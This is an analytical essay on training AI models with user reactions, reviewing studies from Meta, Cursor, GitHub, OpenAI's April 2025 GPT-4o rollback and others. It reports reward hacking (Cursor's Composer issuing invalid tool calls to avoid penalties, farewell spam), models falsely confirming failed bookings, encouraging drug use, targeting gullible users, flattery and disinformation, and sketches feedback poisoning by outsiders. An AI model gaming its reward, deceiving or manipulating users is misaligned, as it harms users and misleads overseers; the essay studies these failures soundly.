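A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37% for this increase, and 0.7% to 19% for the smaller increase of 9.7%. Their calculation treats every prompt as independent. Some people probably send many messages and leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, and the 9.7% increase might be due to chance.

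Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model that learns from comparisons produces scores with no natural zero, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. On the usual scale, if one answer scores *d* higher than another, a rater prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). Applied to the averages in the table, this formula suggests that raters would choose the w = 0 model's answer over the w = 0.1 model's about 52% of the time, and over the w = 0.3 model's about 56% of the time. The loss at w = 0.3 looks real, but it is milder than "16%" suggests.

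The most visible change was in tone. The models trained on hearts were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and ended about half as many messages with a follow-up question. Their answers hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

The reward increased the use of "bye", which nobody wanted. In one case, a user greeted the assistant and the w = 0.1 model replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The w = 0.3 model sometimes said goodbye in every message, especially when the user had typed something unclear. Han and colleagues saw visible reward hacking only in the w = 0.3 model, but "bye" had already almost tripled at 0.1, so the models seem to differ in degree. Users left more hearts on farewells, the classifier learned this pattern, and training produced more farewells, all without any outsider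 faking anything.

### Why the 0.95 correlation was no guarantee

Han and colleagues had good evidence that their classifier worked. For each of ten versions of the chatbot, they compared the average predicted score on the same 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts when live users tried that version, and found a correlation of 0.95. They concluded that the classifier could help screen new versions before release, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

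None of the ten versions had been trained directly on predicted hearts as a reward. They differed for other reasons, such as changes in data or training methods, so the test measured how well the classifier predicts hearts when models differ in ordinary ways. Training on the classifier's score creates new differences and favours whatever the classifier scores too highly.

Suppose, for example, that all ten versions said goodbye in about 0.7% of messages, nearly always when the user was leaving. The classifier could then learn that farewells attract hearts without learning that they annoy people in the middle of a conversation. This error would hardly affect the correlation, because the ten versions rarely said goodbye at the wrong time. But a model trained to raise the score can learn that a farewell scores well anywhere, and it will then say goodbye in the middle of conversations, where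 the classifier is least reliable.

In the live test, the predicted scores still ranked the three versions correctly. They rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The smaller rise in actual hearts could mean that training had exploited some of the classifier's errors, but the gap is within the margin of error, and the predicted and actual figures come from different prompts. At these weights, predicted hearts remained a reasonable guide to actual hearts.

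The bigger problem was that more hearts came with less helpfulness. This could have happened even if predicted and actual hearts had a correlation of 1.

### Four biases in users' reactions

Another team at Meta decided against using reactions in this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement. They measured its breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters during a seven-day test, and its depth, which is how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the version they replaced.

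The team trained classifiers, with the same loss function as Han and colleagues, to predict five signals: whether the user would reply within ten minutes, leave a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down or write feedback. In a small study, predicted replies and thumbs-up largely agreed with the team's main reward model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues nevertheless found these classifiers unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

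- Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. The classifier therefore favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the classifier learns to reward flattery. The team linked this to the over-agreeable version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.
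- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies greatly between uses, for example between romantic role-play and requests for images. A classifier can predict reactions well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the answer.
- A user who was already happy earlier in the conversation is more likely to react well to the next message. The classifier gives too much weight to the earlier mood and too little to the latest answer.

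The first two biases match what Han and colleagues found in a different product, where training on heart reactions produced more farewells and fewer questions. This makes it less likely that the farewells were peculiar to one classifier. The third and fourth biases can make a classifier look accurate in testing while leaving it little basis for choosing between two answers to the same message, and training depends on that choice.

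Nie and colleagues still used predicted replies and thumbs-up, but only to help select training examples. Existing models wrote several answers to a user's message, the team kept the best one if it scored above a threshold, and the new model learned to imitate it. This process, called rejection sampling, leaves less room to exploit the classifier's errors than reinforcement learning does, because the classifier can only select from answers that existing models already write. In reinforcement learning, the model can keep moving towards answers that the classifier scores too highly.

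### The failure of version 12

The main reward in CharacterFlywheel came from paid annotators, who compared pairs of answers and chose the more engaging one. The team trained one reward model on annotated conversations from internal testing and another on annotated conversations from real users. To check a new version, they calculated its win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored its answer above the previous version's.

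Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 won 70.7% of the time according to the reward model based on user traffic, but only 43.7% according to the one based on internal traffic. When real users tried it, engagement breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

Version 12 overfitted a reward built from annotators' preferences about conversations drawn from user traffic. Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as a reason for keeping user reactions out of direct reinforcement learning, but it supports that decision only indirectly, because the reward wasn't built from raw clicks, hearts or replies. If training could exploit a reward based on careful comparisons, it could probably exploit one based on noisier reactions at least as easily, although the team's account of version 12 doesn't test this.

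The reward models also went out of date quickly. When the team tested one on annotations collected after its training, it picked the preferred answer only about 55% to 60% of the time in recorded conversations and 50% to 55% in live chats between annotators and the characters, the latter barely better than guessing. After the team added the newest data to the training set, accuracy on that data rose to about 74% for recorded conversations and 67% for live chats. A chat model that trains for too long against an old reward model is likely to write answers that the reward model can't score accurately.

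Excessive emojis may have contributed to version 12's failure. Their use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce them. But version 11 was one of the most successful versions, so emojis can't be the whole explanation. The reward model also didn't necessarily cause the increase. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text the reward model scored. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

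After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally about 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within that limit and engagement improved again, with version 14 raising breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. The limit is a rule of thumb based mainly on one failure, and the team changed other things at the same time. Disagreement between the two reward models may have been the more useful warning, since one had already scored version 12 as worse than its predecessor.

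### Coding assistants

Programmers have a stronger reason to reject a bad answer than people chatting casually, because they need the code to work. Several companies now train coding assistants on what programmers do with the suggestions.

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

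0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward is more complicated and also considers the size of the suggestion. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for a given number of requests, while seeing fewer that they didn't want. This is an improvement, but a 28% higher acceptance rate doesn't mean the model provided 28% more useful code.

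In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version trained on users' responses as often as every five hours. In live comparisons, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied follow-up.

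Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. It reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid the negative reward by issuing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the model's edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

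The second exploit is the reverse of what happened at Meta, where users rarely rewarded clarifying questions and training on hearts led the assistant to ask fewer. Cursor's system penalized bad edits but not questions, so Composer asked more. Because both outcomes came from how the developer scored cases in which users gave no verdict on an answer, neither shows how many questions users wanted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users, because people trying to finish their work are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. But both exploits occurred because the reward did not capture this, and Cursor's staff had to intervene. The staff expected the model to make drastically fewer edits if they left the second problem alone, so users' reactions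 apparently would not have corrected it.

GitHub's coding assistant Copilot shows how a sensible-looking measure can mislead. GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. According to its article *The road to better completions*, this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company therefore began to count how many suggested characters programmers accepted and then kept. Its newer model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early attempt at reinforcement learning instead produced long suggestions padded with comments, which GitHub described as reward hacking.

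A more direct approach is to train on the code that programmers end up with. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Echo*, with a code-completion tool used by more than 10,000 people a day at the Chinese company Tencent. Their system records where each suggestion appeared, waits until the programmer has moved on, and saves the code left there. The model then learns to write that code itself. Because it learns by imitation instead of by maximising a score, there is no predicted reaction for it to exploit.

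Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share of code that the AI wrote rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. GitHub's experience suggests that an acceptance rate can mislead, although Dong and colleagues call these measures "un-gamifiable". Their training also taught the model when to suggest nothing, which can raise the acceptance rate without improving any suggestion. The much smaller rise in the AI's share of the code is consistent with that. Dong and colleagues also warn that programmers may keep code that is a compromise, such as a quick workaround, in which case the model will learn to write workarounds.

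Longer programming tasks leave fewer user reactions to learn from. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 24 features of an assistant's behaviour, along with any user feedback, so that it could also learn from sessions without feedback. When used to pick the best of eight attempts at standard programming tasks, the model did 15.9 points better than random selection on tasks where the choice could make a difference. This is evidence that the model can recognise working code, which is easier to check than whether a user was satisfied.

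### Noise in written feedback

People also give feedback in words, by thanking a chatbot or telling it that it has misunderstood. Written feedback can contain much more information than a heart, because a complaint often explains what went wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such feedback in two large collections of conversations. WildChat came from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats, and LMSYS came from a site where people compare chatbots.

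Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained some feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. A developer would need software to find such messages at scale, and the software would make errors. When Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort users' messages in full conversations into positive feedback, negative feedback and neither, its labels matched the human ones only 55% of the time.

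Praise was also a doubtful sign of quality. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the chatbot for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers came from attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to continue. These users wanted a particular answer and showed no interest in changing a future model, but a developer who trained on their praise would still reward the model for breaking its rules.

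Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to favour answers that had drawn praise and avoid those that had drawn complaints. The results depended on the model and the test. Vicuna's score barely changed on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more complicated requests, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. Mistral started from a much lower level and mostly improved.

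Liu and colleagues also used the content of the complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite each criticised answer to address the user's complaint, then trained the small models on the rewrites. For comparison, they trained the small models on the stronger model's answers to randomly chosen requests, written without seeing any feedback. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench after training on the rewrites and 6.19 after training on the comparison answers. On WildBench, it scored lower with the rewrites, at 23.4 compared with 28.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess what users left unsaid may make a model worse at following detailed instructions. If so, even a sincere complaint can teach the model something unhelpful for other users.

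### Training on public likes and reposts

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, proposed a way to train on public social-media reactions, which people can copy from one another, and built a prototype called Walter, which writes posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. They scored existing posts as

engagement = 9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes

and subtracted the average score of the author's last five posts containing links. Without this adjustment, anyone with a large following would appear to write well. If a post has 10 reposts, 5 replies and 40 likes, it scores 150. If the author usually scores 120, the adjusted score is 30.

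This formula measures attention regardless of sentiment. A hundred furious replies add 400 points, the same as a hundred grateful ones. Krishnan and Evans recognise that high engagement can come from controversy or manipulation, and that a model trained on engagement alone may learn to write clickbait. They recommend adding separate measures of quality.

The system rewarded Walter's new posts for their similarity to successful past posts, not for their own success. It multiplied a new post's similarity to each past post by that past post's success, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and used the highest result as the reward. A draft that was 0.8 similar to a post with a success score of 0.9 would get 0.72. The model could therefore get a high reward by resembling a popular post, regardless of why that post was popular.

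In an early training run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps, but after about 100 all eight responses in a group were the same, just the article's title and a link. The training method compares each response with its group's average, so identical responses give the model nothing to learn from. Krishnan and Evans call this reward hacking. The lack of a learning signal can explain why the model kept giving this response, but not why it started. Penalties for faults such as repetition are a more likely cause, because a bare title and link avoided them. Krishnan and Evans later found that the combined penalties could outweigh the positive rewards, and cut the penalties sharply.

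Krishnan and Evans tested a very small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on six prompts. After training, all of its responses were complete, up from 67%, and the share with significant repetition fell from 28% to 17%. They describe these figures as preliminary. They planned to measure how the posts performed on Bluesky but had not yet done so, so the results don't show whether a model trained this way would attract more likes, replies or reposts.

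## What happens when a model is optimised hard for approval

Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions but optimised for them fairly mildly. Other researchers have deliberately optimised much harder, some to find the point at which a rising score stops meaning better answers, and others to see what a model learns to do when its users are easy to please.

### Why the score and the true quality part

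A reward model's score for an answer is part truth and part error. Choosing the highest-scoring answer favours good answers, but it also favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Suppose quality and error are unrelated, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average. More generally, the real share of the gain is

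variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Error of this sort makes progress slower than it looks, but it never reverses it.

Optimising for a reward model's score can first improve answers and then make them worse if the reward model's errors grow as the answers become less like the ones it learned from. Say raters preferred answers with one reassuring sentence to answers with none. The reward model may then score ten reassuring sentences above one, though no rater ever compared the two. Adding the first reassuring sentence raises both the quality and the score, but adding more makes the answers worse while the score keeps rising.

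Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the combined effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to compare pairs of answers and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against the newly trained models and checked the results with the gold model.

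Their simplest method was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers to a question and the small reward model picks its favourite. The gold score of the chosen answers, measured from a starting point of zero, followed the curve

true score = d(a − bd)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, *a* is how quickly optimisation raises the score at first, and *b* is how quickly that benefit declines. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the score is 0.9 at *d* = 1 and 2.4 at *d* = 4. It peaks at 2.5 when *d* = *a*/(2*b*) = 5, then falls to 2.4 at *d* = 6 and back to 0 at *d* = 10.

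These values make the arithmetic easy, but they describe an unusually robust reward model. In best-of-n sampling,

d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a distance of about 2.4, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 3.2. A distance of 5 would take nearly 200 billion answers to the same question. Any reward model that fails within the range tested must have a larger *b* relative to *a*. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after looking at samples of up to 1,000 answers and only then tested it on samples of up to 60,000, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to data they already had.

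Reinforcement learning produced a different curve:

true score = d(a − b ln d)

On this curve the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n.

A developer who watched only the small reward model's score would have had no warning, because that score kept rising. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model did not help much either, since it had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

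### What later work confirms and revises

Some newer methods train a model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

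The true score doesn't always rise and then fall as optimisation increases. If a reward model scores every answer exactly 3 points too high, it still ranks them perfectly, so selecting answers by its scores does no harm, however strong the selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses an example of this kind to show that an imperfect proxy does not have to produce a rise and fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n and some related methods, the true score has at most one turning point under certain conditions. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A review, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of such methods, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

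Gao and colleagues could not find a neat rule for how much extra preference data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the divergence from the starting model (the *d*² of the earlier formulas), the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

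While *K* is below roughly ln *M*, the gain rises in proportion to *d*, as it does at the start of the best-of-n curve. Above that limit, the data cannot support any more improvement, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by only about 0.7.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish very quickly. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences, or by training a model instead of selecting among its answers.

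This matters for engagement rewards because their main attraction is the amount of data they provide. If a user reaction were as useful as one of these comparisons, going from a million reactions to a billion would raise the achievable gain by only about 22%.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied a reward based on public approval. They trained a large model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and its predictions matched the votes 79% of the time on stories it had not seen. They treated this model's verdicts as ground truth for training smaller judges, then used those judges to train story-writing models.

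Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on stories written by people, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing model reached a higher peak when it trained with the verdict-only judge. Writing models trained with verdict-only judges also fell less from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 60 points on a chess-style rating scale, compared with 130 points for those trained with reasoning judges. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. But among the reasoning judges, one that was 79.2% accurate produced a better writer than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

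In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of a writing model began with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, but a person reading ten of them would. A different judge preferred the stories from verdict-only training in just 42 of 80 comparisons, so it is unclear whether human readers would find them any better.

Two of Raychev and colleagues' results complicate the idea that less optimisation is safer. Weakening the pull towards the starting model improved the true score over the range they tested, probably because the models held closest to it had not yet come near their peak. With reasoning judges, larger writing models peaked earlier, at around step 130 for the largest and step 320 for the next largest. Gao and colleagues found that models of two sizes peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, but the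 results may be compatible because steps and distance are different measures.

All these experiments treat a large model's scores as the truth. They can show a reward model drifting away from the approval it is supposed to predict, but they don't account for people approving of the wrong things. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their work, and for a model trained on likes it may be a bigger problem than the drift.

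### Changing the user as well as the answer

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users who sometimes approve of the wrong things. After each round of conversations, the users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on these ratings. They repeated this until the users' satisfaction stopped rising.

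There were four situations:

- A user talks to a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as using drugs, and approves if the chatbot encourages it.
- A user asks for help booking a ticket, but the booking system returns an error that the user can't see.
- A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and asks for advice.
- A user asks a political question that reveals the user's own opinion.

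Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, and the political one agreed with extreme views. The booking assistant learned to say that failed bookings had gone through. It also learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather, so that the failure would not matter.

The advice situation goes furthest beyond a change of style. The simulated user's later ratings depended on how things turned out, and Williams and colleagues had users who took the harmful action enjoy it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, more users went ahead, and the ratings rose. Whereas a model that says "bye" too often exploits a reaction users already have, this one raised its reward by changing what users did and therefore how they reacted. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic, since few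 people would feel grateful to a chatbot after their first cigarette.

Another experiment tested what happens when most users give sensible feedback. In the therapy situation, only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behave properly with the other 98%. It could identify the gameable users from background information in the conversation, which described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model still targeted them when the descriptions did not say they were gullible.

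To see why such a small group can matter, suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 70% of the time and of encouragement 30% of the time. For the other 2%, the approval rates are 30% for honest advice and 90% for encouragement.

| Behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 69.2% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 31.2% |
| Encouraging only with the 2% | 70.4% |

A model does best by being honest unless it can tell users apart, in which case it gains another 1.2 percentage points by targeting the minority. That gain would look like a small, welcome improvement on a developer's dashboard.

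### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Training on gameable feedback often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. A test that sends the same questions to every model is unlikely to include the cues that trigger targeted behaviour.

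Before training, Williams and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it considered harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every situation. In the therapy and political situations, the filter caught most of the obvious harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through. In the booking situation, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. Users might never have noticed this steering, although they would eventually have discovered the lie.

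Letting the model reason before it answered did not help prevent harmful advice. In its written reasoning, it nearly always justified that advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence of any intention to manipulate. The result does suggest that developers can't rely on reasoning to stop behaviour that training has rewarded.

The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

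### Competing for an audience

A model can also learn from being chosen over a rival. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people read both versions and each picked one, and the model trained on the majority's choice. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

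Another model, GPT-4o, then checked 1,024 new messages for each task against the original descriptions, biographies and articles. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's.

| Task and model | Win rate | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
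| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the invented details were small. A pitch for a watch case said the case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, when the article had reported at least 78. The models added these details despite instructions to be truthful.

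El and Zou conclude that models behave worse as they become more competitive, but the evidence varies a great deal between tasks. On social media, the number of Qwen's posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. In sales, its misrepresentation rose by 40%, or about four more pitches, and the audience barely preferred the pitches it wrote after training. Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell. El and Zou's summary of the election results pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, which was trained by a different method.

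They repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and location instead of by short biographies. The trained models again won more often. Populist rhetoric rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation in sales by 18%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly, although it had risen by 22% with the first audience. The behaviour a model learns when optimised for approval therefore depends on the audience, and some of the harms in the first experiment may come from that simulated audience's preferences.

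### How much simulated audiences can show

GPT-4o-mini simulated all 20 members of El and Zou's audience. These simulated members probably share many of the model's biases, which a majority vote would not remove, whereas 20 people with different biases would partly correct one another. El and Zou also note that a simulated audience may prefer writing that resembles its own. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated most of the users, and GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in the advice situation.

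Simulated users also don't face the consequences of what a chatbot tells them, such as arriving at the airport without a ticket or receiving a watch case made of the wrong material. Real customers can return the product, leave a bad review or stop using the chatbot, and any of these might discourage the behaviour if the developer counted them. The experiments therefore probably overstate the problem for lies that people soon discover, but perhaps not for flattery, which a user might never have reason to regret.

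El and Zou tested one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56.2%), very close to its win rate with the simulated audience. The gain in persuasion therefore carried over to people, at least in sales. The participants chose between descriptions without buying anything, so the test can't show whether they would have punished a false claim later.

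Williams and colleagues mainly found that if some users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users, training can teach it to target them. Their experiments can't show how many such users exist, because the researchers set that number in advance. Some evidence suggests that real people don't always notice or reject manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed invasions of privacy and commercial bias, but often missed flattery and wordiness or accepted them as normal. Most resisted manipulation when they recognised it as deceptive, while a smaller group accepted or even preferred it when it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. The study is too small to estimate how common that is, and nobody trained a model on the participants' choices.

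### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI reported that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

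OpenAI had made several changes at once, including to how the model used memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

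Adding a second reward can weaken the first, even if the first is unchanged. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs-up makes up more than a fifth of the total weight, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main reward still ranks the two correctly.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The new model did well on automated tests, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had gone into the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to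 do well on them.

In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This fits the A/B result, since a compliment that is pleasant on the first day may be tiresome or harmful after a month.

The episode is good evidence that this problem can get past a large developer's checks and reach users, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs data contributed. Meta's researchers published a comparison of versions with and without hearts, but OpenAI did not publish one for its new reward. It said that each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI also did not report any faked ratings, and sincere reactions from ordinary users are enough to explain what it described.

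### Engagement bait without engagement data

Chatbots often end an answer by offering to continue, for example by asking whether the user would like some ways to do what was just discussed. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* that these endings can become more common even when the model isn't trained to keep people talking.

Researchers trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary preference-based reward model, which used no data on whether anyone replied, returned or tapped a heart. One version answered directly, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers compared each version's answers before and after reinforcement learning.

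| Average change per answer | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers ending with engagement bait | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Answers praising themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |
| Length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points | +6.8 | +3.1 |

The second row covers phrases such as "Here is a comprehensive response". The reward model may have learned to favour such features from the people whose preferences it was trained on, or it may have generalised badly from answers that were better for other reasons. Some of the closing offers may have been useful, so the increase may not all be reward hacking.

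In another test, Bhaskar and colleagues deliberately made the reward wrong by giving a modest bonus to every answer containing the word "absolutely". The bonus was half the standard deviation of the reward model's scores. At the start, the word appeared in 1% of answers from the model that reasoned before answering and 3% of the other model's. After 70 training steps, the figures were 96% and 19%, and by step 100 both were at least 95%.

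Removing engagement data from training would not remove engagement bait, because a chatbot may also learn to end every answer with a question from paid raters' preferences. Training on engagement data can even reduce the bait. Meta's assistant, for example, asked fewer questions when it was trained on users' heart reactions. Whether a chatbot ends its answers with questions therefore doesn't reliably show whether it was trained on users' reactions.

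## How outsiders can distort user feedback

In the cases so far, training went wrong without anyone faking reactions to change the system. In feedback poisoning, someone fakes reactions for that purpose. These reactions only have to enter the training data and influence training, even if they don't fool any person.

### What an attacker needs

An attacker needs access to the feedback channel. Anyone with an account can usually rate a public chatbot's answers, but outsiders can't easily join a developer's paid annotators or use a coding tool that runs only inside one company.

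False reactions must also make up enough of the feedback to distort it, which is easier when honest reactions are rare. Users of Meta's assistant left a heart on about 0.1% of messages, so a million ordinary messages would produce roughly 1,000 hearts. If the developer counted every heart, someone who sent another 1,000 messages and left a heart on every answer would supply about half of all the hearts with about a thousandth of the traffic.

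Attackers' reactions also have to get past any filter. A developer can't simply discard praise for strange or harmful answers as the work of attackers, because Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users praise such answers too.

Finally, the attack has to be profitable. A company might sell more if a chatbot recommended its product, but the developer may never train on the ratings the company submits, or other rewards may outweigh them. If success would be worth $50,000 and has a 10% chance, the attack is profitable on average only if it costs less than $5,000.

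### Teaching a model something false

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with only an ordinary user's access could teach a model something false. The attacker could choose what to ask and which answers to approve, but could not write the answers. So the attacker asked questions that led the model to give the false answer some of the time, and approved it when it appeared.

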